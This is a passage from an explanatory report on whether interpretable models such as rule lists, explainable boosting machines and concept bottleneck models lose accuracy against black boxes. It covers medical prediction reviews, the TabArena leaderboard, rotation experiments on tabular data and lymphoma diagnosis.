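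In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 medical studies that had used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict the same outcome in the same patients, with 282 comparisons in all. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, which had problems such as unclear validation, machine learning did better, by a margin equivalent to raising an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

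This is probably the best single piece of evidence from before 2020 that readable models lose no accuracy, because nobody picked the problems to make them look good. But the estimated difference of zero had a wide margin of error, so an AUC of 0.75 for logistic regression is compatible with anything from 0.71 to 0.78 for machine learning. The machine learning group also included single decision trees, which may have lowered its average. And a logistic regression with dozens of weights is not always readable.

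Newer reviews of particular conditions mostly find small gaps in accuracy, but they differ on which type of model is more accurate. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* covers patients who have had a heart attack. Complex models did very well on training data, but on validation data logistic regression had the higher C-index, 0.80 to 0.76. The C-index is a version of AUC for events that happen over time. *Risk prediction models for malnutrition in cancer patients* cites two studies in which machine learning often had a slightly higher AUC than logistic regression.

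*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict when a stroke treatment will reopen an artery without helping the patient, and it shows how such averages can mislead. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 and machine-learning models 0.81, but machine learning did slightly better in the studies cited that tried both methods. The averages mix different hospitals, patients and inputs, so only direct comparisons can measure how much accuracy a simpler model loses. The machine-learning models' AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, which the reviewers attributed to small samples and overfitting.

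Which model is most accurate seems to depend heavily on the available inputs. In *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions*, a study of Australian patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.62, a random forest 0.60 and XGBoost 0.55. In an earlier study of older people with heart failure, XGBoost did better than the random forest, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.77. The Australian researchers point out that the earlier study had detailed laboratory results, medication records and measures of physical activity, and a narrower group of patients. If that explanation is right, black boxes may become more accurate than interpretable models as hospital records get more detailed, and past ties would be a poor guide to future results. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction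 Modelling*, call for shifting attention from the choice of model to the quality of the data.

### How far chosen cases can support a general claim

One good example can refute the claim that readable models are always less accurate, and the FICO model comes close to being one. Rudin makes the broader claim that black boxes rarely have a significant advantage on data with meaningful columns. Because that claim is about frequency, examples can support it only if they are a fair sample of the problems it covers.

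Even a fair sample would have to be larger. If someone picked three high-stakes problems at random and found no loss of accuracy in any of them, the true share of problems with a loss could still be as high as 63%, because at that share three random problems would all show no loss 5% of the time. Bringing that limit down to 5% would take 59 random problems with no loss in any of them.

The people who built the readable models also chose the problems, and a team whose rule list is much less accurate than a random forest has less reason to publish, so these cases are not a random sample. The same selection affects the pneumonia model that supporters often add to the list. The cases also share features that favour simple models: a few thousand records, a few dozen inputs at most, and outcomes that depend heavily on factors nobody recorded. Even if readable models matched black boxes on every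 problem of this kind, that would be weak evidence about how they would perform for an insurer with ten million customers.

Even if the general claim is false, a court or hospital can check whether it holds for its own records by fitting CORELS and a well-tuned black box to them, which takes an afternoon. If the black box is more accurate by a clear margin on enough test cases, the proof of optimality rules out a poor search for rules as the reason. The institution then knows roughly how much accuracy it would lose by using a list of that length, and can try a longer list or a different kind of readable model before giving up on readable models.

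## Additive models against the best black boxes on tabular data

When a short rule list is clearly less accurate than a black box, the usual next thing to try is a generalized additive model (GAM), the sum of one curve per input. For a yes-or-no outcome with d inputs, the formula is

log-odds of yes = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d) + sum over chosen pairs of fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), which equals 0 when the probability p is 50%. The constant β₀ is the starting point, and each single-input f is a curve. Each fᵢⱼ is a heat map of the joint effect of two inputs beyond their separate curves. Without such a term, the model couldn't give high blood pressure more weight in older patients than in younger ones. When the outcome is a number, such as a house price, the sum is the prediction itself.

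### How an EBM fits its curves

An explainable boosting machine builds up all the curves together, a little at a time:

1. Start with the same prediction for everyone, based on how common the outcome is.
2. Take the first input and fit a tiny tree, using that input alone, to the errors the model currently makes.
3. Add a small fraction of the tree's output, often about a hundredth, to that input's curve.
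4. Do the same for the second input, then the third, and so on. Return to the first and repeat for up to thousands of rounds.
5. Freeze the curves, choose some pairs of inputs, and fit their heat maps in the same way.

Gradient-boosted trees are also sums of small trees, but each tree can mix age with income and blood pressure, so nobody can isolate the effect of age. In an EBM, every tree in the age curve uses only age, so the trees add up to one function of age, which the software stores as a lookup table and draws as a plot. Training cycles through the inputs in small steps so that no input gets credit for an effect merely because it came first.

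EBMs choose the pairs with an algorithm called FAST, which ranks them by how much each would reduce the errors left over from the single-input curves (Krishnamoorthy, 2026, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*).

Suppose a hospital has an EBM that predicts who will die of pneumonia. A 72-year-old patient with asthma might get these contributions:

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
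|---|---|
| Constant | −2.1 |
| Age 72 | +0.4 |
| 32 breaths a minute | +0.5 |
| Normal blood urea | −0.2 |
| Asthma | −0.3 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.1 |
| Total | −1.6 |

The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + exp(1.6)), or 17%. Without asthma, the total would be −1.3 and the risk 21%. These numbers are invented, but the minus sign for asthma comes from a real model.

### Asthma and pneumonia

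Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and colleagues described that model in 2015. It was a GAM with pairwise terms, the direct forerunner of today's EBM, fitted to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. According to the model, having asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. The doctors explained that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made these patients low-risk.

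Researchers had found the same pattern in the 1990s, when they compared several methods for predicting deaths from pneumonia. A neural network was the most accurate, but they decided against using it on patients because a rule-learning program trained on the same data had produced the rule that asthma lowers risk. The network had probably learned this rule too, perhaps along with other mistakes that nobody had noticed. With the additive model, doctors could find the asthma term and set it to zero or redraw it without changing any other term.

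Caruana and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so they lost no measured accuracy by using a model they could read. But the case is better evidence for the value of reading a model than for its accuracy. The asthma pattern was correct for the test patients because hospitals had treated them the same way as the training patients. Correcting the term would probably have lowered the test AUC slightly, so a developer who looked only at test scores would have kept the dangerous version.

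Someone who prefers black boxes can answer that the pattern is easy to find in any model. Change "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record, run the network again, and the predicted risk goes up. With a few dozen inputs, a developer could check every one like this. Repairing the network is harder. If the developer deletes the asthma column and retrains, the network may recover the pattern from related columns, such as other lung problems. (Retraining a GAM without the column can have the same result, which is why it helps to edit the curve instead.)

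### Benchmarks that found little or no gap

In 2024 Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of GAM against seven standard machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data. Billa and colleagues call this strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. The study is a fair test of the models commonly used at the time, but it predates the current generation of tabular foundation models.

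The benchmark by Billa and colleagues compares only interpretable models, on 216 real datasets, so its main use here is to show which of them should represent the rest. On the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, the EBM ranked first and was significantly more accurate than every other method except symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation. The EBM also stayed among the top three when the test cases had a different range of outcomes from the training cases. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, it had a slight edge, but the other methods' results overlapped too much for a stable ranking. Billa and colleagues also could not predict which method would be most accurate from a dataset's size, noise or class balance. An EBM is therefore a sensible first choice, but for a yes-or-no outcome it is still worth trying several interpretable models to find the best one.

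Krishnamoorthy compared EBMs with tuned black boxes on 40 datasets in July 2026. The study also included RuleFit, which takes rules from an ensemble of trees and keeps a small weighted subset.

| Model | AUC, all 40 datasets | AUC, 24 real datasets | Size on real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9188 | 0.9080 | 2,278 table cells |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.9174 | 0.9094 | 3,051 leaves |
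| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.9168 | 0.9079 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9118 | 0.9003 | 133 rules and weights |

The EBM had the highest average AUC overall, but 16 of the datasets were artificial. Krishnamoorthy had designed them to test how well models handle interactions, and many contained the kind of two-input pattern that an EBM represents with heat maps. On the real datasets, LightGBM was ahead of the EBM by only 0.0014, and XGBoost was level with the EBM.

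The larger drop is between the EBM and RuleFit, 0.0077 on the real datasets. On this panel, keeping the whole model small reduced performance a little more than keeping the effects additive, which barely reduced it. By Krishnamoorthy's count, the EBM had more parts than XGBoost, but the count overstates how hard the EBM is to understand, because a hundred cells for age form one plot that a doctor can read at a glance.

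Krishnamoorthy was introducing a different interpretable method, so he had no obvious reason to favour either EBMs or boosted trees. He tuned his black boxes fairly little, though. Searching for good settings took about eight seconds per data split for LightGBM and 21 seconds for the EBM.

### TabArena and the new black boxes

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public leaderboard with much heavier tuning. Most methods can be run with 200 random settings besides the default, and several of the resulting models can be combined into an ensemble. The team went through 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data, data that were really images, and anything that was not a true prediction task. The 51 include the home-equity credit records from the FICO challenge and the Pima diabetes data from Hand's table.

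Developers keep adding new models. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. Here are some of them, with the tuned and ensembled version of every method except the two foundation models, which ran on default settings:

| Entry | Elo rating (higher is better) | Average error reduction needed to match the best method |
|---|---|---|
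| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear and logistic regression | 988 | 33.8% |

The EBM is more accurate than a random forest, the black box that Breiman graded A+ for prediction, but less accurate than boosted trees and much less accurate than the foundation models.

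Cheng and colleagues pretrained their own foundation model, also called TabAbax, entirely on artificial tables. A program makes each table by drawing a random diagram of causes and effects, picking a random function for each link, and generating the rows. The network is then trained to predict one variable from some of the others. After training on a vast number of these tables, it can take a hospital's past cases and their outcomes as input, along with new cases, and predict the new outcomes in one pass without changing its weights. TabAbax has about 29 million weights, and each prediction can also depend on every past case in the input.

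Tuning explains some of the difference between this leaderboard and the smaller studies. On default settings, LightGBM and the EBM have similar ratings, at 1,184 and 1,192. Tuning and ensembling add 227 points to LightGBM but only 63 to the EBM. A researcher who tunes lightly may therefore find the two models tied, when more computing time would put LightGBM ahead. Tuning can't explain all of the difference, because CatBoost has a rating of 1,361 without any.

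### What an Elo gap is worth

Elo ratings come from chess. On TabArena, two models "play" each other on every dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. If model A has a rating D points above model B, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

CatBoost is rated 146 points above the EBM, so it should have the lower error on about 70% of the datasets, or 36 of the 51. Kumo-Tabular is rated 703 points above the EBM, so it should have the lower error on about 98%, or 50 of the 51. Kumo-Tabular's rating is uncertain by 100 points or more, but its lead is so large that this hardly changes the expected share.

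Elo ratings count a win the same whether the margin is 0.0001 or 0.1. *Distance from the Best*, a tutorial for the benchmarking package evaluma, shows how this can mislead, using four made-up models on six datasets. One model comes second on every dataset and has the highest Elo rating. Two others each come first on three datasets and last on the other three. On average, though, the first model would need to remove 61% of its errors to match the best model on each dataset, compared with 46% for the other two.

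That second measure is TabArena's "improvability", the last column of the table above. For one dataset it is

(model's error − lowest error of any model) / model's error,

and TabArena averages it over the datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 − AUC. To see roughly what the figures mean, suppose the averages held exactly on a dataset where the EBM has an AUC of 0.800. Its error is 0.200, and the best method's error is 20.6% lower, at 0.159. Working back from their own percentages gives the other models' scores:

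| Model | Error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.240 | 0.760 |
| EBM | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| CatBoost | 0.191 | 0.809 |
| Kumo-Tabular | 0.166 | 0.834 |

CatBoost beats the EBM 70% of the time, but by only about 0.01. Many hospitals and lenders would probably accept that loss for a model they could read and correct. Kumo-Tabular's lead over the EBM is nearly four times as large, and almost as large as the EBM's lead over a linear model. Someone who values an EBM for being more accurate than logistic regression can't easily dismiss a gap of that size.

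Improvability can also mislead. It is a percentage of the model's error, so a small difference in accuracy can look large when errors are rare. If one model is right 99.8% of the time and another 99.9%, the first has an improvability of 50%. The "best method" is whichever of the 99 entries did best on the test cases, which nobody could have known beforehand. Averaging over 51 datasets can also hide variation between them, such as a large gap on clean data and almost none on noisy records.

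EBMs have also fallen further behind the best models on the leaderboard, even though they are no worse than before. When Erickson and colleagues launched it in 2025, CatBoost's improvability was 7.6% and the EBM's was 14.4%. Both figures have since risen by several points, presumably because better models joined. A study that found EBMs level with boosted trees in 2024 may have been right, but it is weak evidence of how far EBMs trail the best models today.

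CatBoost's advantage also depends on the type of outcome. It should beat the EBM about 64% of the time on the 38 classification datasets, and 89% of the time on the 13 where the outcome is a number. This is a little surprising, because the benchmark by Billa and colleagues found the EBM's clearest lead over other interpretable models on that kind of data, though the best interpretable model for a task isn't necessarily close to the best black box. Thirteen is also a small number of datasets, and the EBM's rating on them could be almost 190 points too high.

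### How far to trust the leaderboard

Several of the people who built TabArena also build models that compete on it, including the foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL and the neural network RealMLP. One of them, Frank Hutter, is affiliated with PriorLabs, which develops tabular foundation models. Erickson and colleagues declare these interests and publish their code and results. They agreed on the range of settings for the EBM with its developers, and they slightly favoured it by not stopping its training at the one-hour limit.

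The October figures come from a report in which employees of Bairong, a Chinese company, present TabAbax and rank it 11th of the 99. They have a reason to choose flattering comparisons with other foundation models, but no obvious stake in how EBMs compare with CatBoost.

A more serious concern is that all 51 datasets are public. Developers can try many designs and keep the ones that do well on them, and some may be among the real tables used to pretrain a network. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, some of which test models on later time periods or on groups of people missing from the training data. Kumo-Tabular leads there too, but its expected win rate against tuned and ensembled LightGBM is about 83%, compared with 96% on TabArena. The foundation models' advantage is probably real but smaller under conditions closer to actual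 use. BeyondArena has no EBM entry, so we can't tell whether the gap between EBMs and black boxes also narrows there.

The EBM's best entry in TabArena blends the predictions of EBMs with different settings. If the blend averages probabilities, as is usual, it is no longer exactly additive in log-odds, and a reader would have to read several sets of curves. The best single setting has a rating of 1,220, so the loss from using one set of curves is a little larger than the table suggests. Erickson and colleagues also did no feature engineering, or reworking of the columns to suit the problem. Good preparation, which Rudin's claim assumes, might help the EBM catch up, as it helped logistic regression on the FICO data, but it might help the black boxes just as much.

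### What the curves can hide

Even when an EBM is accurate enough, its curves can mislead. Suppose a lender's data include each applicant's age and the number of years since their first job, and nearly everyone started work at 20. These three models then give almost everyone the same relative risk:

| Model | Change in log-odds per year of age | Change per year since first job |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | 0 |
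| B | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| C | −0.05 | +0.03 |

In each model, the two effects add up to −0.02 a year. But a reader would conclude from model C that a longer working life makes people riskier, and from model B that it makes them less risky. Test data can show which model is right only if they include enough people whose working life is unusually long or short for their age, such as someone aged 50 who started work at 45. Compared with a typical 50-year-old, that person's log-odds are the same in model A, 0.25 higher in model B and 0.75 lower in model C.

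An EBM's small steps tend to share the effect between correlated inputs, as in model B. This seems more sensible than model C, but it comes from the fitting procedure rather than from evidence in the data. Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that different GAM algorithms can learn contradictory models that are equally accurate. A doctor can read a curve to see what this model does and catch a mistake like the asthma term, but can't learn from it what causes the outcome.

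Pairwise terms make an additive model harder to interpret. Thirty inputs form 435 possible pairs. If age has its own curve and also appears in six heat maps, its effect on one patient's prediction is the sum of seven numbers, and the age curve alone may give the wrong impression. Developers can limit the number of pairs, though this may reduce accuracy.

Krishnamoorthy raises a different worry, that FAST may overlook two inputs that matter only in combination. For example, two drugs might each be safe alone but dangerous together. His own results give this worry little support. On an artificial dataset with two such pairs hidden among 100 inputs, the EBM had an AUC of 0.956, close to the 0.960 of the method he had designed to find them. LightGBM had an AUC of 0.870. The EBM's result makes sense because, if the single-input curves explain nothing, the pair's whole effect remains in the leftover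 errors, where FAST can find it.

Standard EBMs have no terms that combine three inputs, so they can't represent a pattern that appears only when three inputs are considered together. Boosted trees can represent such a pattern but may not learn it. On an artificial dataset of this kind, all six of Krishnamoorthy's models performed close to chance, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52.

### Making foundation models readable

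Some researchers are trying to keep the accuracy of tabular foundation models while making part of them readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* replaces the network's last step with an explicit weighted average of past outcomes:

predicted risk = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ.

Here yᵢ is 1 if past patient i died and 0 if not, and the weights add up to 1. If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third died, the predicted risk is 70%. A doctor can look up those three records and judge whether the comparison is reasonable. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of existing foundation models.

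A 2026 study by Biloš and colleagues makes the lack of a visible loss less surprising. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the study found that tabular foundation models with quite different designs reach similar accuracy and make their final predictions by simple similarity comparisons. The networks may therefore already have been doing something close to taking a weighted average of past cases.

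The weights, however, come from a network with millions of parameters. The doctor can see that the model treats two patients as similar, but not why. It might be because they have the same pattern of kidney function, or because the same clinic recorded both. The doctor can understand only the last step, and only if a few cases have most of the weight.

GAMformer, a 2024 model, keeps the whole prediction readable. It is also a network pretrained on artificial tables, but it outputs the curves of a GAM, which anyone can then use without the network. In its developers' tests, it was about as accurate as other leading GAMs. If pretraining only makes a GAM as accurate as an EBM, the accuracy gap between the EBM and Kumo-Tabular probably has more to do with the additive form than with how the EBM fits its curves. One model with an early design isn't enough to establish this, since a stronger network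 might still find better curves.

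## Why the cost depends on what the inputs mean

The datasets on which EBMs came close to boosted trees had columns such as age, income or blood pressure. Nobody would expect an EBM to do as well on photographs by fitting one curve per pixel. Rudin and colleagues put tabular and raw data at opposite extremes. In tabular data, each column is "a meaningful predictor of the output on its own". In raw data, such as images, sound files and text, a single pixel, bit or word is of little use by itself. Rudin's claim that black boxes rarely have a significant advantage is mainly about tabular data.

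Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, note that swapping two columns of a spreadsheet loses no information. Swapping pixels scrambles a picture, because what it shows depends on which pixels are next to each other. A model that handles each input separately ignores how the inputs are arranged, which loses information in a picture but not in a table.

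### A strip of four pixels

A row of four pixels is enough to prove that additive models can fail on pixels. Exactly two of the pixels are bright, and the label is yes if they are next to each other and no otherwise. If 12 means that pixels 1 and 2 are bright, the label is yes for 12, 23 and 34, and no for 13, 14 and 24.

Suppose a model gives each bright pixel a score and predicts yes when the total exceeds a threshold t. To get 12 and 34 right, it needs

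s₁ + s₂ > t and s₃ + s₄ > t, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ > 2t.

To get 13 and 24 right, it needs

s₁ + s₃ ≤ t and s₂ + s₄ ≤ t, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ ≤ 2t.

They can't both be true. Giving dark pixels separate scores doesn't help, because each pixel is bright once and dark once across patterns 12 and 34, and likewise across 13 and 24, so the two pairs still have equal totals. Every additive model without interaction terms therefore gets at least one of the six patterns wrong, however much data it has. It can get the other five right, for example with scores of 0, 3, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5.

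If someone supplies the feature "adjacent pair present", a single rule classifies every pattern correctly. A small decision tree on the pixels would also work here, checking pixel 1, then pixel 2 if pixel 1 is bright or pixel 3 if it is dark. But the tree grows with the picture. A strip of 1,000 pixels has 999 adjacent pairs, and a leaf that predicts yes can cover at most two of them without also accepting a pair that isn't adjacent. The tree therefore needs at least 500 leaves that predict yes, while the model with the feature still needs one rule.

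In real photographs the useful features are things like ears and wheels, and nobody knows how to define an ear in terms of pixels. Deep networks learn such features from examples. Text is a less extreme case than Rudin and colleagues' grouping suggests, because the word "awful" in a film review is informative on its own.

### Mixing the columns of a table

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, approached the question from the other side, by taking good columns and spoiling them. They first compared random forests and boosted trees with neural networks on 45 tabular datasets, using up to 10,000 training cases for most of the tests and about 400 rounds of tuning. The tree-based models were more accurate. The team then rotated the data, which replaces the columns with mixtures of them. With age and income on a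 common scale, a rotation by 45 degrees gives the new columns

u = (age + income) / √2 and v = (income − age) / √2.

The rotation loses no information, because age equals (u − v) / √2. But the condition "age > 1" becomes "u − v > √2". A tree tests one column at a time, so it can only approximate this slanted boundary with a staircase of splits.

After random rotations of all the columns, the neural networks were more accurate than the tree-based models. One type of network, the ResNet, was as accurate as before. Its first layer computes weighted sums of all the inputs, and its random starting weights favour no direction, so rotating the data makes no difference to how well it learns. This is a handicap when the original columns are already a good way to describe the data, because the network has to learn from examples which directions matter. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a proof by Andrew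 Ng that, in the worst case, the number of training cases such a method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Their tables had many such columns. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when the team removed the less important half.

The experiment compares black boxes with each other. Rule lists and EBMs also handle columns one or two at a time, so rotation should hurt them too, but the team didn't test this. The team also dropped any dataset on which a linear model came within 5% of both a ResNet and boosted trees, because they considered it too easy. Rudin would expect readable models to do well on those datasets, so the remaining 45 can't show how often readable models match black boxes.

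Newer experiments mostly fit the idea that the choice of columns matters. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) compared an ordinary network with a variant whose training depends on the original inputs, using small pictures of clothes. Both were right 85% of the time. When the researchers added as many random pixels as there were real ones, the ordinary network was worse at ignoring them.

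Qiao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RoFE*, found a case where rotation helps. They gave tabular foundation models image embeddings, lists of hundreds of numbers that a network produces to summarise a picture. Rotating compressed versions of these lists raised AUC by roughly 0.02 to 0.03 when there were 10 to 100 labelled pictures per class, but made no difference when all the labelled pictures were used. The gain seems to support the feature explanation, because an embedding's columns have no individual meaning to lose, although Qiao and colleagues attribute it to rotation preserving information about how much each column varies, which the models would otherwise discard. They also left ordinary table columns unrotated, so they did not repeat the 2022 test.

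Pretrained networks have since overtaken trees on tabular data, as *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) also found for small and medium datasets. This is consistent with the rotation result, because Qiao and colleagues' experiments show that rotating the inputs changes these networks' predictions. Unlike a ResNet, these networks depend on which columns they are given.

### Diagnosing lymphoma from cell measurements

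Flow cytometry produces as many numbers as a photograph, but each number has a meaning, which is how much of a particular protein one cell carries. A laboratory stains a blood sample with antibodies, and a machine measures the proteins cell by cell. Specialists diagnose lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells, partly by looking for groups of cells with unusual amounts of particular proteins.

*Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FlowXAI that works similarly. Its rules are thresholds on the protein measurements, and they sort the 50,000 cells in each of a sample's tubes into groups. Several sets of rules each use these groups to assess the sample, and a decision tree combines the results. FlowXAI labels a diagnosis confident, probable or challenging depending on how much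 the rule sets agree.

The team compared FlowXAI with a published deep network at telling types of lymphoma apart. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), on which 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than chance:

| Model | Training samples | Test samples counted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 18,274 | All | 83% |
| FlowXAI | 15,594 | All | 81.8% |
| FlowXAI | 15,594 | Confident and probable (89%) | 85.1% |
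| FlowXAI | 512 | Confident (49%) | 87% |
| FlowXAI | 512 | Probable (30%) | 62% |
| FlowXAI | 512 | Challenging (21%) | 23% |

Thrun and colleagues say that FlowXAI performed comparably with about a hundredth of the training samples, but their figures give a ratio of 36 to one. With 512 training samples, FlowXAI beat the network on the half of cases where it was most confident and did much worse on the rest. The network had no option to set aside its own difficult cases.

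With similar amounts of training data and every test sample counted, the rules were about one point behind. That gap is approximate because the two models had different test samples. It is still a small loss for threshold rules on such detailed data, as we would expect from the feature explanation. Each rule is readable, but it is less clear whether a doctor could follow the whole committee of rule sets.

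The choice of proteins also seemed to matter more than the number of examples. Hairy cell leukaemia was easier to recognise than two other lymphomas, although it made up only 1% of the samples. Thrun and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how well the chosen antibodies separate the diseases.

### Meaningful inputs or noisy outcomes?

The theory that noise favours simple models offers another reason why readable models do well on tables. Court and hospital records have both meaningful columns and noisy outcomes, so a tie on such records can't tell us which is responsible. Other kinds of data could:

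| Data | Gap if noise is the whole reason | Gap if meaningful columns are the whole reason |
|---|---|---|
| Court records | Small | Small |
| Tables with almost no noise | Possibly large | Small |
| Photographs with many wrong labels | Small | Large |

Label noise alone would not make an interpretable model of pixels as accurate as a deep network. Suppose the interpretable model misclassifies 45% of photographs and the deep network 5%. If 30% of the labels are randomly flipped, the measured errors become 48% and 32%, which still leaves a gap of 16 points. Rudin therefore adds a second condition in her 2025 paper, that simple functions must be able to represent the complicated ones sufficiently well. Whether they can depends heavily on the inputs, as the four-pixel example shows, so her account already relies on part of the feature explanation.

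The rotation experiment is the clearest evidence that columns matter separately from noise. Rotating a table changes its columns but not its outcomes, which stay exactly as noisy as before, yet rotation reversed the ranking of trees and networks.

Simple models do well on some tables with almost no noise and badly on others. Holte's one-column rule was almost perfect on the mushroom data, where a tree made no mistakes, so noise can't explain why the simple rule did so well. But an additive model fails on a poker table that lists the suit and rank of five cards, when the task is to recognise a flush, in which all five have the same suit. Everyone understands "card 3 is a heart", but it isn't evidence for or against a flush without the other four cards. The model fails here for much the same reason as it does on the strip of pixels. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded poker, chess and other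 tasks where the columns fully determine the outcome, because they think most real tables are very different. Their benchmark therefore can't show how large the gap is without noise.

Poker also shows that a column can be easy to understand and still be a poor input for a readable model. Rudin and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by requiring each column to predict the outcome on its own. But this makes their claim nearly true by definition, because a sum of single-column effects will naturally do well if each column is a good predictor. The claim could still be false, because columns that predict well separately can also interact, and Seet and colleagues note that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate.

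The randomness in yes-or-no outcomes can also give an advantage to methods that start from the original columns, provided that few of those columns matter. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) considers outcomes that depend on only a few of d columns, where the training data record a yes or no for each of n people. Any method that ignores the orientation of the columns then has an excess error of at least some constant times (d − 1)/n. The same methods could recover the pattern if they were trained on the true probabilities instead.

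Both explanations are compatible with some loss of accuracy on tables. Tabular foundation models are well ahead of EBMs on TabArena, where the columns are mostly meaningful and many of the outcomes are presumably noisy.

### Moving the complexity into the features

A sceptic could say that good features only move the complexity elsewhere. FlowXAI's rules are simple partly because immunologists spent decades working out which proteins to measure. A borrower reading the FICO model can't see how anyone arrived at the "external risk estimate". At the extreme, a bank could feed a black box's prediction into a one-line rule and call the result interpretable.

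Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, provide a good test of this objection, because they used language models to supply the features. Their Aug-GAM classifies text by adding up a score for each short phrase:

1. Split the training texts into phrases of up to a few words.
2. Run each phrase separately through BERT, an early language model, to get an embedding.
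3. Learn a single list of weights that turns any embedding into a score.
4. Store every phrase with its score in a dictionary, and discard BERT.

A plain additive model has to learn each phrase's score from the texts that contain it. That is hard when, as in their financial news data, 91% of three-word phrases appear only once. BERT gives similar embeddings to similar phrases, so a rare phrase can borrow evidence from common ones. These are the percentages of correct answers on test texts:

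| Dataset | Phrase counts alone | Aug-GAM | BERT trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 85.0 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.8 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.0 | 89.5 | 93.6 |

Better features closed up to 60% of the gap between phrase counts and BERT, but hardly any on the tweets. The remaining gap is four to six points, presumably because a sentence's meaning depends on more than the sum of its phrases.

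The sceptic is right that nobody can follow how BERT arrived at a phrase's score, but the score is fixed after training, and a person can look up "not very good", see whether its score is sensible and change it if not. The FICO borrower can't do that with the external estimate. The objection depends on whether someone can check a feature without trusting whatever produced it. A dictionary of 100,000 phrases is too large to check in full, though a reader can check every phrase that contributed to one prediction.

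A newer method leaves much less to check. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) had a language model write short rules as computer code. The model is given up to 100 training cases at a time and writes one rule, which a program tests on all the training data before the model writes another. The finished classifiers typically had about 5 to 14 rules and ran without the language model. On five text tasks with 750 training examples, their average error was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for an older rule-learning algorithm that used the same kind of word tests.

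Kumar and colleagues also replaced all the names in eight tables, including column names such as "age", with meaningless labels. The average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. An ordinary tree algorithm would do equally well with either set of names, because it uses only the values. The language model can also use what it knows about age, so meaningful names helped its accuracy. The tests on tables did not include a standard black box such as boosted trees, so they don't measure how much accuracy using the rules loses.

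Photographs are harder to handle this way. Aug-GAM can discard BERT because many phrases recur word for word in new texts, so their scores can be stored in a dictionary. An ear, for example, almost never appears as the same pixels in two photographs, so at present a neural network is usually needed to recognise it in each new one.

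## Image classifiers built from concepts and prototypes

Even if only a neural network can recognise an ear in a photograph, designers can have the network score the image for a list of parts or properties, then turn those scores into a label with a calculation that a person can follow. Rudin has helped build such systems for identifying birds and predicting breast cancer.

### Predicting the concepts first

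A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first, a neural network, scores an image on each concept in a fixed list, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". The second predicts the label from those scores alone. People have to mark the concepts as well as the label in each training image, but the finished model needs only the image.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways of training the two stages:

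- *Independent*: train the first stage to predict the concepts and the second to predict the label from the true concepts, then join them.
- *Sequential*: train the first stage, then train the second on the scores the first one produces.
- *Joint*: train both at once, minimising the loss on the label + λ × the sum of the losses on the concepts.

When λ is near zero, the joint model is an ordinary network, and its scores need not measure the concepts they are named after. As λ grows, the joint model approaches the sequential model.

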